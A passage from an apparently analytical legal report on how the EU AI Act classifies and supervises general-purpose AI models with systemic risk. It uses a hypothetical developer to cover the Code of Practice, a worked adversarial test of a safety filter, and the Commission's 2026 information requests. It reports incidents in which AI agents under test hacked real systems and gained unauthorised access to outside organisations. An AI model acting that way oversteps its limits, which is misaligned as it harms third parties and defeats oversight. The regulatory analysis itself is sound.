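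That probably goes too far for models above the threshold. Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, extends the presumption to systemic risk itself. A recital cannot override an article, but Article 52 also refers to the provider's failure to demonstrate that there is no systemic risk. So even on the reading Hacker and his co-authors prefer, Cedar would gain another argument but still bear the burden of persuasion. Their reading would make more difference below the threshold, where the Commission has no presumption to rely on and would have to prove the risk as well as the capabilities.

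Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. That uncertainty mostly disadvantages whoever has the burden of persuasion, which is the provider above 10^25 floating-point operations and the Commission below that threshold.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support enforcement of the Act. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results and the number of users. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the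 market because of its reach if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

Suppose a company distils a leading model into a much smaller one, using 3 × 10^24 operations that count towards the compute threshold. The Commission would need benchmark results or other evidence to justify treating the small model as equivalent. If the results were as ambiguous as Cedar's, the Commission should not designate the model as posing systemic risk, and the extra duties would not apply. Those duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

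After a designation, it is up to the provider to request a reassessment, which it can do after six months at the earliest. European Commission rules require the request to contain "objective, detailed and new reasons", so repeating earlier objections will not be enough. The Commission "may decide" to reassess but does not have to. No designation appears to be on public record as of October 2026.

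### A protein model outside both routes

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger versions, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through an online service with safety filters.

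In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) compared ESM3's capabilities with a seven-step account of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four steps easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. These judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, without laboratory measurements. The paper also cites researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world danger. Whether ESM3 is dangerous is therefore an open question, and a provider with systemic-risk duties would have to investigate it.

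The presumption does not apply to ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. But at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training that version on the 771 billion tokens they report would take only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the figure probably belongs to the largest version.

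Designation also fails, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins. They also give a model built only to simulate physical systems as an example of one that is not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues point out that Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and conclude that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, although the same words would cover a language model that can read genetic data.

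The Commission could still try to designate a biological model, since its guidelines are not binding and allow for exceptional cases in which a model fails the usual criterion but shows significant generality. A recital also describes models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained with self-supervision on a large amount of data. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy, preferably along with revised guidelines. Amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a model that is not general-purpose would be more robust but slower. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods.

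If the Commission chose designation, it would have to establish both that ESM3 is general-purpose and that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The best evidence would come from careful tests of how much the model adds to a would-be attacker's abilities. But the Act requires a provider to run such tests only after its model is classified as having systemic risk, so ESM3's provider may never have run them.

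### Why the Act counts operations

Training compute is an imperfect guide to risk. The European Commission itself calls it "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Hacker and colleagues note that advances in computing efficiency and in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, have weakened the link between compute and capability. A threshold based on compute can also miss a small model that hospitals or banks rely on, or include a very large one that hardly anyone uses.

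The Commission defends using compute on the ground that providers can estimate it fairly easily. This is a strong argument for using compute to trigger a presumption. If dangerous capability were the trigger, the Commission would have to prove the disputed fact before it could rely on the presumption. Before training begins, Cedar can work out how many operations it will take, and the Commission can check the figure against Cedar's chips and electricity bills. Benchmark scores come later, and a developer has more ways to influence them.

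A threshold that is easy to apply will misclassify some models, and the Act provides a correction for each kind of mistake. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous general-purpose model below it. The second correction is harder to make. Cedar knows its own model and has good reason to contest a mistake, whereas a company below the threshold has no reason to report one, and the Commission may not know what to look for.

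The threshold is still 10^25 in the Act as amended to July 2026. The Commission must change it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Commission (2025) has released six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. Raising the threshold tenfold would spare companies like Cedar the work of rebutting the presumption. To designate Cedar's model, the Commission would then have to justify its decision on the same ambiguous virology score.

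## The Code of Practice: how a frontier developer shows that its risks are acceptable

Suppose the Commission rejects Cedar's arguments and still classifies its model as having systemic risk. Cedar then has to meet the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act, which apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, and the heavier ones in Article 55. It can do this by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code requires Cedar to decide whether its model's risks are acceptable and to give the AI Office its reasons, but no official has to agree with Cedar before the model goes on sale.

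### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 sets duties on documentation, copyright and training content for every model provider. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), providers must give information both to the AI Office and to companies that build the model into their own systems. A developer with a dangerous model could meet all these duties, as long as its records were complete and its copyright policy sound.

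Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (quoted from RGPD's online copy, *Article 55*), including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

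Article 55 does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the developer define which risks are acceptable, justify the definition and then apply it. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere.

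The Code, as written, is demanding for a minimum standard. It often requires "state of the art" methods, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. The high-risk rules that apply to Alder's recruitment program use a milder standard, the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A court might not apply the Code's definition to Article 55, but a company that signs the Code accepts that definition.

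### The framework

Cedar first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The Framework sets out when Cedar will run quick tests during development, who is responsible for which risks, and how Cedar will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Cedar must also estimate when one of its models will reach the next level of danger. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, released a free template based on the Code, so Cedar can copy much of the structure, but it still has to work out its own thresholds.

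Cedar must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before launch. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the compute threshold, so the Framework is due no more than six weeks after Cedar learns this. Cedar learns it before training starts, and the training run alone takes 42 days, so Cedar has to commit to the Framework's thresholds before anyone can test the finished model. This makes it harder to choose thresholds to fit the results. Cedar can revise the Framework later, but it must send the AI Office the new version with a changelog explaining how and why the Framework changed.

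Every signatory with such a model must examine four risks: that the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, escape human control, enable large-scale cyberattacks, or manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers. Cedar also has to look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or concentration of power, and write scenarios of how each one could happen.

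For the four compulsory risks, Cedar must define "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Cedar then compares its model with the tiers and adds a safety margin of "appropriate" size, which must allow for tests that missed some of what the model can do, improvements made after testing, and users who get around the safeguards.

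Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, Cedar may develop, release or use the model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Inconclusive evidence should therefore stop a release, so Cedar has the burden of persuasion. But Cedar itself decides whether it has met that burden. It also chooses its own standard of proof, because the Code does not specify how sure the company must be.

### One risk, from threshold to decision

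This example uses invented figures to trace Cedar's decision on biological weapons. A biology graduate with no experience of viruses wants to grow a dangerous one. At tier 1, the model adds little to what this person could find with a search engine. At tier 2, it raises the share of such people who can write a workable laboratory plan by at least 15 percentage points. At tier 3, it helps experts create something new.

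Cedar's forecast of 78% on a virology test does not determine which tier applies, because a model can answer exam questions and still be a poor guide for a beginner. Cedar therefore runs a human uplift study, one of the methods listed in the Code. It recruits 200 biology graduates and gives half of them a search engine and the other half the model. The model must have as few safeguards as possible, because the Code requires testers to be as good at drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it. Experts grade the participants' plans without knowing which tool each person used. Of the 100 people in each group, 20 produce a workable plan with the search engine and 30 with the model.

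The increase is 10 points, below the threshold of 15. The sampling error, calculated as for Alder's bias test, is about 12 points either way, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 22 points. The high-risk rules did not expressly require Alder to allow for this uncertainty, but the Code requires Cedar to do so through its safety margin. If the margin is three points, Cedar applies tier 2 from 12 points, and the model stays in tier 1. A six-point margin lowers the threshold to 9 points, which puts the model in tier 2. A margin covering the whole sampling error would lower the threshold to about 3 points.

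Suppose Cedar chooses six. Tier 2 does not rule out a release, but Cedar's Framework requires safeguards at that level. Cedar therefore trains the model to refuse dangerous questions and adds a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Cedar hires testers to attack the filter, and they get a detailed answer in 12 of 1,000 attempts.

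Cedar could report that the filter blocks 98.8% of attempts. But if the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.988^100). If Cedar suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 6% per account, although a determined attacker can open more accounts. If Cedar let people download the model's parameters, it could not rely on the filter at all, because they could run the model without it.

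The filter also works only if nobody steals the parameters. The Code requires Cedar to protect them at least against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. This commitment does not apply if a more capable model is already free to download.

Cedar must then estimate the probability and severity of the remaining harm, using either numbers or labels. It writes "unlikely" and "high impact", decides that the risk is acceptable, and releases the model. A more cautious company with the same results might wait until its filter let fewer attempts through. The Code contains no figure that the AI Office could use to determine which company made the right decision.

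### The Model Report

Cedar has to explain its decision in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so Cedar cannot leave out the 12 successful attacks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples help an official see, for example, whether the model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

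The Code requires reasons for some parts of Cedar's account and only a description of others.

| Subject | Wording in the Code |
|---|---|
| Criteria for accepting a risk | "describe and justify" |
| Conclusion that the risks are acceptable | "a detailed justification" |
| Testing without an outside evaluator | "a justification" |
| Departing from a listed security measure | "a justification" |
| How the company decided to release the model | "a description" |
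| Safeguards the company would need at each tier | "a high-level description" |
| Plans for developing the model over the next six months | "a high-level description" |

Cedar mainly has to give reasons where it made a judgement or wants an exception. The weak point is the description of safeguards at each tier. Cedar could promise "enhanced monitoring" at tier 3 without having worked out what that would involve, and would have to give details only once a model reached that tier.

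The justification must also state the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. For Cedar, one condition might be a new technique for getting past the filter. If such a technique appears, or if Cedar has other reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds, it must update the report. It must also update the report at least every six months while the model is among Cedar's most capable, with a few exceptions. If Cedar wants to make a change that undermines the justification, such as giving the model new tools, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

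Serious incidents are another reason for an update. Cedar must send the AI Office an initial report within two days if its model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, within five for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes disclosures from July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute and two frontier developers. During capability tests, AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The institute alone recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. After an event like that, a developer would need to correct a Model Report that assumed its tests were safely isolated.

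Cedar must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office considers Cedar to be acting in good faith, Cedar may send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding. Cedar does not have to wait for a reply in either case.

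A developer's Model Report is separate from its system card, the public document on testing that many developers release with a new model. Their contents overlap, and *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes Model Reports as "basically system cards". But a system card published in 2026 can leave out thresholds, margins or unflattering samples that the AI Office has to see. The Act's confidentiality rules cover the Model Report, and the Code entitles the public only to a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

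### Evaluators from outside the company

The Code normally requires Cedar to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. Cedar must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators and attach any available reports from them to the Model Report, subject to confidentiality.

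An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management. The Code does not specify whether a fee creates such dependence. A university group that takes one contract from Cedar is probably independent, while a start-up that gets most of its income from Cedar probably isn't. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may fall somewhere between the two. As a safeguard, Cedar must describe the access and resources it provided, or have the evaluators give this information directly to the AI Office.

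There are two exceptions. First, Cedar needs no outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and Cedar must not know of any other difference that would make it materially more dangerous. The reference can be a model on the market before the Code was published, even if nobody has assessed it under the Code, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Because a new flagship model usually scores higher than the last one, this exception mainly helps with smaller and cheaper versions.

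Cedar may also go ahead if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty, perhaps by widening its margin from six points to eight. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, thinks very few people are qualified to assess frontier models, so companies may need this exception often.

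After release, Cedar must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These outside evaluations are a useful check on the pre-release tests, though Cedar still sets the criteria for who gets access.

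### What following the Code achieves in law

Following a harmonised standard gives a model provider a presumption of conformity under Articles 53 and 55, as it does for providers of high-risk systems. Until such a standard exists, a model provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that a code gives no such presumption, and Samwald and colleagues write in the Code that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Even if Cedar follows every measure in the Code, the AI Office can conclude that it failed to mitigate a risk, without first having to rebut a presumption.

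Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission", so they clearly have the burden of production. The word "demonstrate" suggests that they also have the burden of persuasion in this assessment, because a provider that leaves the Commission in doubt has arguably not demonstrated that its means are adequate. To impose a fine, the Commission would still have to establish an infringement.

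According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that adhere to the Code benefit from "increased trust", and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. Companies that do not adhere must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares the measures with the Code. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. According to Skadden, adherence is also a relevant factor when the Commission sets a fine.

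These are promises about how the Commission will use its discretion. EU law protects legitimate expectations, meaning that people can sometimes hold an authority to clear assurances on which they relied. A company that followed the Code and was still fined could try this argument, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, which would count against the company.

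In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council changed who assesses a code. Under the original Article 56(6), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, jointly assessed whether a code covered Articles 53 and 55. The Commission now makes that assessment, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result. The amendment also removed from the paragraph the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it general validity across the EU.

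Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, so a company outside the Code could argue that no approved code exists. It would gain little, because it would still have to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, as would every signatory if the argument succeeded.

### Who signed and who refused

In August 2025, Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that the Code had about 26 early signatories. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signatories can withdraw at any time, which may explain the difference.

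xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It objected to the copyright provisions as overreach, and must now show by other means that it meets the duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The second complaint has some merit. Article 55 requires a provider to test its model, but does not expressly require outside evaluators or free access for researchers after release. Because the Code is voluntary, Meta can leave these measures out and argue that its own are adequate. But if it uses a gap analysis to make that argument, it will have to explain each omission, so the Code still affects what Meta has to prove.

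Meta could submit its Frontier AI Framework. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's comparison of how developers manage risk, lists it alongside similar documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The European Commission accepts compliance reports from non-signatories through the same electronic channel that signatories use for their Frameworks and Model Reports.

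### Whether developers should set their own criteria

Cedar chose the tiers, the test and the margin, and then concluded that its model was safe enough to sell. A company under pressure to launch has an obvious reason to prefer a margin of three points to one of six. If a model reaches the highest tier, Cedar has to define another tier above it, but it can still release the model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The chapter does not prohibit any capability outright.

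The usual defence is that regulators don't know enough to set the criteria themselves. The Code's recitals describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and a 15-point limit written into law could be out of date before it applied. Christoph points out that the AI Office unit for models with systemic risk is small. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An understaffed regulator that guessed at limits might block harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

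This is a good reason to let developers propose criteria, but a weaker reason to let them release a model before anyone has reviewed those criteria. Rejecting a poor justification takes less knowledge than writing a good threshold. For example, an official who doesn't know the right margin can still see that three points is too small for a test with a sampling error of twelve points.

The AI Office should also learn quickly, because it receives unredacted Frameworks and Model Reports from competing companies that do not see one another's. If Cedar acts only at 15 points while three rivals act at 8, the AI Office can ask why. It has grounds to ask because the Code requires a Framework to be state of the art, and therefore better than the best practice accepted among providers. But this comparison only exposes a company whose criteria are weaker than everyone else's. If competition led all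 the developers to relax their criteria together, best practice would become weaker too, and no company would stand out.

A minimum tier for the best-understood risks would prevent this. The AI Office could propose one when it reviews the Code, which it has said it will do at least every two years, so by July 2027. Signatories will be free to decline the new version. But a developer that declined would have to demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance, and the Commission could ask why the developer's threshold was weaker than the new minimum.

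## The information requests of August 2026

Cedar must answer questions about its Model Report, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers. It first used this power later that month, in letters to more than 30 companies.

### The incidents and the letters

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked into a popular platform for programmers during security tests, and Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* in The Star. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that officials confirmed both companies had told the Commission before the incidents became public. One official left open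 whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

Sources differ on when the letters went out. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers and so is well placed to know, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for all the letters, because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The 29th was a Saturday, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, so the later date may be that of her post. The Commission confirmed the letters again on 1 September, about a week after sending them.

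Sources also differ on the number of companies. In October Virkkunen said that questions about security had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models and questions about copyright to about twenty, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Together these roughly match her spokesman's earlier total of more than 30. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright letters alone, probably because it confused them with the total. The Commission at first withheld the recipients' names, but Virkkunen later confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

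### Two sets of questions

The security letters asked whether developers protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough to stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. They also asked what access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. These details come from Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026), which summarises an interview Virkkunen gave to Euractiv. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds the question of whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which bears directly on the July incidents.

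Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, and Article 55 does not expressly include it. A company that refused to sign the Code, as Meta did, could therefore reply truthfully that only its own staff had tested the model without admitting a breach. The Commission would still have to show that the testing fell short of Article 55.

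The copyright letters went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. The companies had to supply the summaries and describe how they comply with EU copyright rules. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, so the Commission had a sign of a possible breach before it wrote. It may not have known whether the duty already applied, because providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. A company can therefore give a complete answer by stating the release date if its only model dates from spring 2025, but not if it launched its first model in 2026.

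The Commission did not write to every provider, partly because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Skipping those providers saves work for a small office and gives companies a reason to talk early. But a company probably risks less by being vague in an informal conversation than in a reply to a formal request, which carries a specific warning about fines.

### What Article 91 allows

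The legal basis for the letters is a short provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 91*. Its first paragraph lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, which Cedar should already have and only has to send. It also lets the Commission request "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance, which can require Cedar to write something new, such as a monthly count of the attacks that got past its filter.

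Under Article 91, the Commission can request information without suspecting a breach, provided that the request has a purpose connected with compliance and the questions are necessary for that purpose. The provider therefore bears the burden of production from the first letter. By contrast, under the amendments that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, the AI Office needs "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance" before it opens a formal investigation into an AI system.

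Under the second paragraph, the AI Office "may initiate a structured dialogue" before the request goes out. This step is optional, so Cedar cannot refuse to answer on the ground that no dialogue took place.

The third paragraph lets the scientific panel, a group of independent experts, ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The panel acts through a rapporteur and needs the authorisation of at least a third of its members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, but that requires a simple majority. A minority of the experts can therefore seek the evidence they would need to persuade the rest. They cannot write to Cedar themselves, and the Commission may refuse to do so for them. Before it sends a request, the Commission must also find that access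 to the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

Article 91(4) requires every request to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The purpose matters most to a provider that wants to object, because nobody can tell whether a question is necessary without knowing what it is for. In a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's demand for information from HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. A court might be less strict with requests under Article 91, which requires no suspicion, but a request that gave its purpose only as "compliance with the AI Act" would be open to the same complaint.

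Under the fifth paragraph, the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested". Cedar's lawyers may send the reply, but Cedar remains fully responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

### Whether a "simple" request needs an answer

According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, that phrase means a request that a company may ignore. If the Commission wants to compel an answer, it adopts a formal decision. The July amendments added the same distinction to the AI Act through Article 75a, which covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Article 91, which covers models, has no such distinction.

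| | Simple request (Article 75a) | Decision (Article 75a) | Request to a model provider (Article 91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers covered by the warning about fines | Incorrect or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading |
| Must the letter mention review by the Court of Justice? | No | Yes | No |

One company can fall under both articles, so the title alone does not show which column applies. OpenAI, for example, provides both AI models and ChatGPT, a system built on them. But the reported questions concern training summaries, model security and model evaluation, which are duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55. Article 91 is the provision for checking those duties. Agence Europe reported before August that Virkkunen expected requests for information to "become mandatory" once the new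 powers took effect, and Christoph wrote that the AI Office could compel providers from 2 August.

On this reading, a provider that ignored the letter broke the law, whatever the letter's title. Article 101, the provision on fines, lists failure to comply with a request as a separate ground, so the Commission can fine a provider for silence even though the warning that Article 91 prescribes mentions only incorrect, incomplete and misleading answers. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini also says in The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company for refusing a request even if the company has broken no other rule.

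A provider that did not reply might still be able to use the title to avoid a fine. The Commission can fine a model provider only for acting intentionally or negligently, and a company could say that it gave the words "simple request" their usual meaning in EU law. This defence would be good if the letter also described the reply as voluntary, as Article 75a requires for simple requests, but poor if the letter cited Article 91 and warned of fines. The letters are not public. A careful regulator would send a second letter without the word "simple" before trying to punish anyone. The Commission has not needed to, because every company replied.

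The same issue arises if Cedar answers the questions about its filter but leaves out those about outside evaluators. Under Article 91, an incomplete answer is in itself a ground for a fine, whereas under a simple request about an AI system, the omission would carry a fine only if it made the rest of the answer misleading.

A provider's failure to reply would not prove that it had broken any other rule. Article 91 does not allow the Commission to presume that a model is unsafe because its provider did not reply. The Commission would still bear the burden of persuasion on Article 55 and would have to look for evidence elsewhere.

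### What a company may refuse to say

EU law gives companies a limited right not to incriminate themselves. The leading case is *Orkem*, which the Court of Justice decided in 1989. The Commission was investigating a suspected cartel in the plastics industry and had ordered Orkem to answer questions. The Court held that a company must supply the facts it knows and hand over its documents, even if the Commission can use them to prove an infringement. But the Commission may not force a company to give answers that might admit an infringement the Commission has to prove. The Court allowed the questions about when producers had met and who had attended. It annulled those that asked Orkem to describe the method for dividing up sales quotas, because any description would have conceded that the quotas existed.

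No court has applied *Orkem* to Article 91, but the reasoning should carry over, since both involve a compulsory request from the Commission and a possible fine. Suppose the AI Office writes to Cedar about its filter, which let through 12 of 1,000 attacks. The Office can ask how many attacks succeeded and when Cedar found out, because those are facts. It can demand every test report and the emails about the release, even if an engineer wrote in one of them that the filter was not ready. It cannot make Cedar answer "Why did Cedar release the model with inadequate safeguards?", because answering would mean admitting the breach.

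The question "Why did Cedar consider its safeguards adequate?" is more neutral and harder to classify. Cedar will want to answer if it had good reasons, but if it had none, an honest reply comes close to admitting a breach, and Cedar could invoke *Orkem*. The AI Office can avoid the dispute by asking for the justification in the Model Report, which Cedar had to write before it released the model. A missing justification is itself evidence.

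The right therefore protects an AI developer less than it protects a member of a cartel. Cartels try to leave no written record, so the Commission may need someone to explain what the members agreed. A model provider must record its tests and reasoning before anyone asks, and *Orkem* does not protect those records because they are documents.

Cedar might object that the law forced it to write those documents. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights distinguished statements extracted under compulsion from material that exists independently of the suspect's will. A justification written to satisfy a regulator doesn't fit either description neatly. The objection is probably still weak, because the duty applies to every provider of such a model, long before there is any suspicion, and a company that signed the Code agreed to write the justification in this form.

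Individuals have more protection than companies. Italy's financial regulator fined a man €50,000 for failing to cooperate with an insider dealing inquiry, after he delayed a hearing and then declined to answer questions. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a person may stay silent if the answers could establish their liability for an offence that carries penalties of a criminal nature. This right covers questions of fact as well as requests for admissions, but it does not excuse failing to turn up or using delaying tactics. The Court also declined to extend its case law on companies to individuals.

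The ruling makes little difference to Cedar, because requests under Article 91 go to the provider, which here is a company. Cedar's head of safety may have to help prepare the reply, but the information belongs to Cedar. The ruling could help someone who develops and releases a general-purpose model alone, since a provider can be a natural person. If the possible fine counts as criminal in nature, that developer could refuse to answer even factual questions. *DB v Consob* concerned spoken answers, so it is a weaker basis for withholding documents.

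The right also depends on whether the company has to answer. In *Dalmine* (2007), a steel tube cartel case, the Court of Justice rejected a company's complaint about self-incriminating questions because the company had been free not to answer them. The Commission therefore cannot treat the August letters as voluntary when a provider objects to a question and as binding when it stays silent. If Article 91 compels an answer, *Orkem* should apply.

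### Replies and further questions

By 9 November all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The replies are not public. On 6 November the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices.

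Some reports already describe the Commission's dealings with the two companies as an investigation, including Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had found them insufficient. Virkkunen was more cautious in November. According to ECO, she told the Portuguese journalists that requests for information always come first and that opening investigations is also possible.

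OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, whatever the quality of their safeguards, because the incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act because of its research exemption. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, a definition that fits poorly with an agent escaping from a laboratory test.

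The exemption is weaker if the model was already on sale, because the testing then did not come before its release. A developer that keeps testing a released model still has the duties in Article 55, including adequate cybersecurity protection for the model. The answer to the November question about which models were involved may therefore determine whether the Act applies. It is also hard to refuse to answer by citing the exemption, since the Commission needs the answer to check whether the exemption applies.

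The AI Office had another reason to write again. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about the July incidents in advance, so her complaint must concern other cases. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

If she is right, a duty to hand over information will not be enough. A company that keeps few logs could honestly say it knows of two incidents when there had been five. The Commission could fine the company for an incorrect answer only by showing that the company had been at least negligent. It was therefore sensible to ask in August how developers monitor their models, because a company that cannot count its incidents has to explain why it isn't tracking them.

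## Model evaluations and fines: what the Commission must prove

Suppose Cedar has released its model, and the AI Office still cannot tell whether the safeguards work after reading the Model Report and Cedar's replies to an information request. The Commission can test the model itself, ask Cedar to change or withdraw it, and fine Cedar. It needs little evidence to begin testing and somewhat more to demand changes. To impose a fine, it must establish that Cedar broke the law intentionally or negligently. Uncertain test results can therefore be strong enough to justify a demand for better safeguards but too weak to justify a fine.

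| Step | What the Act or its procedural rules require first |
|---|---|
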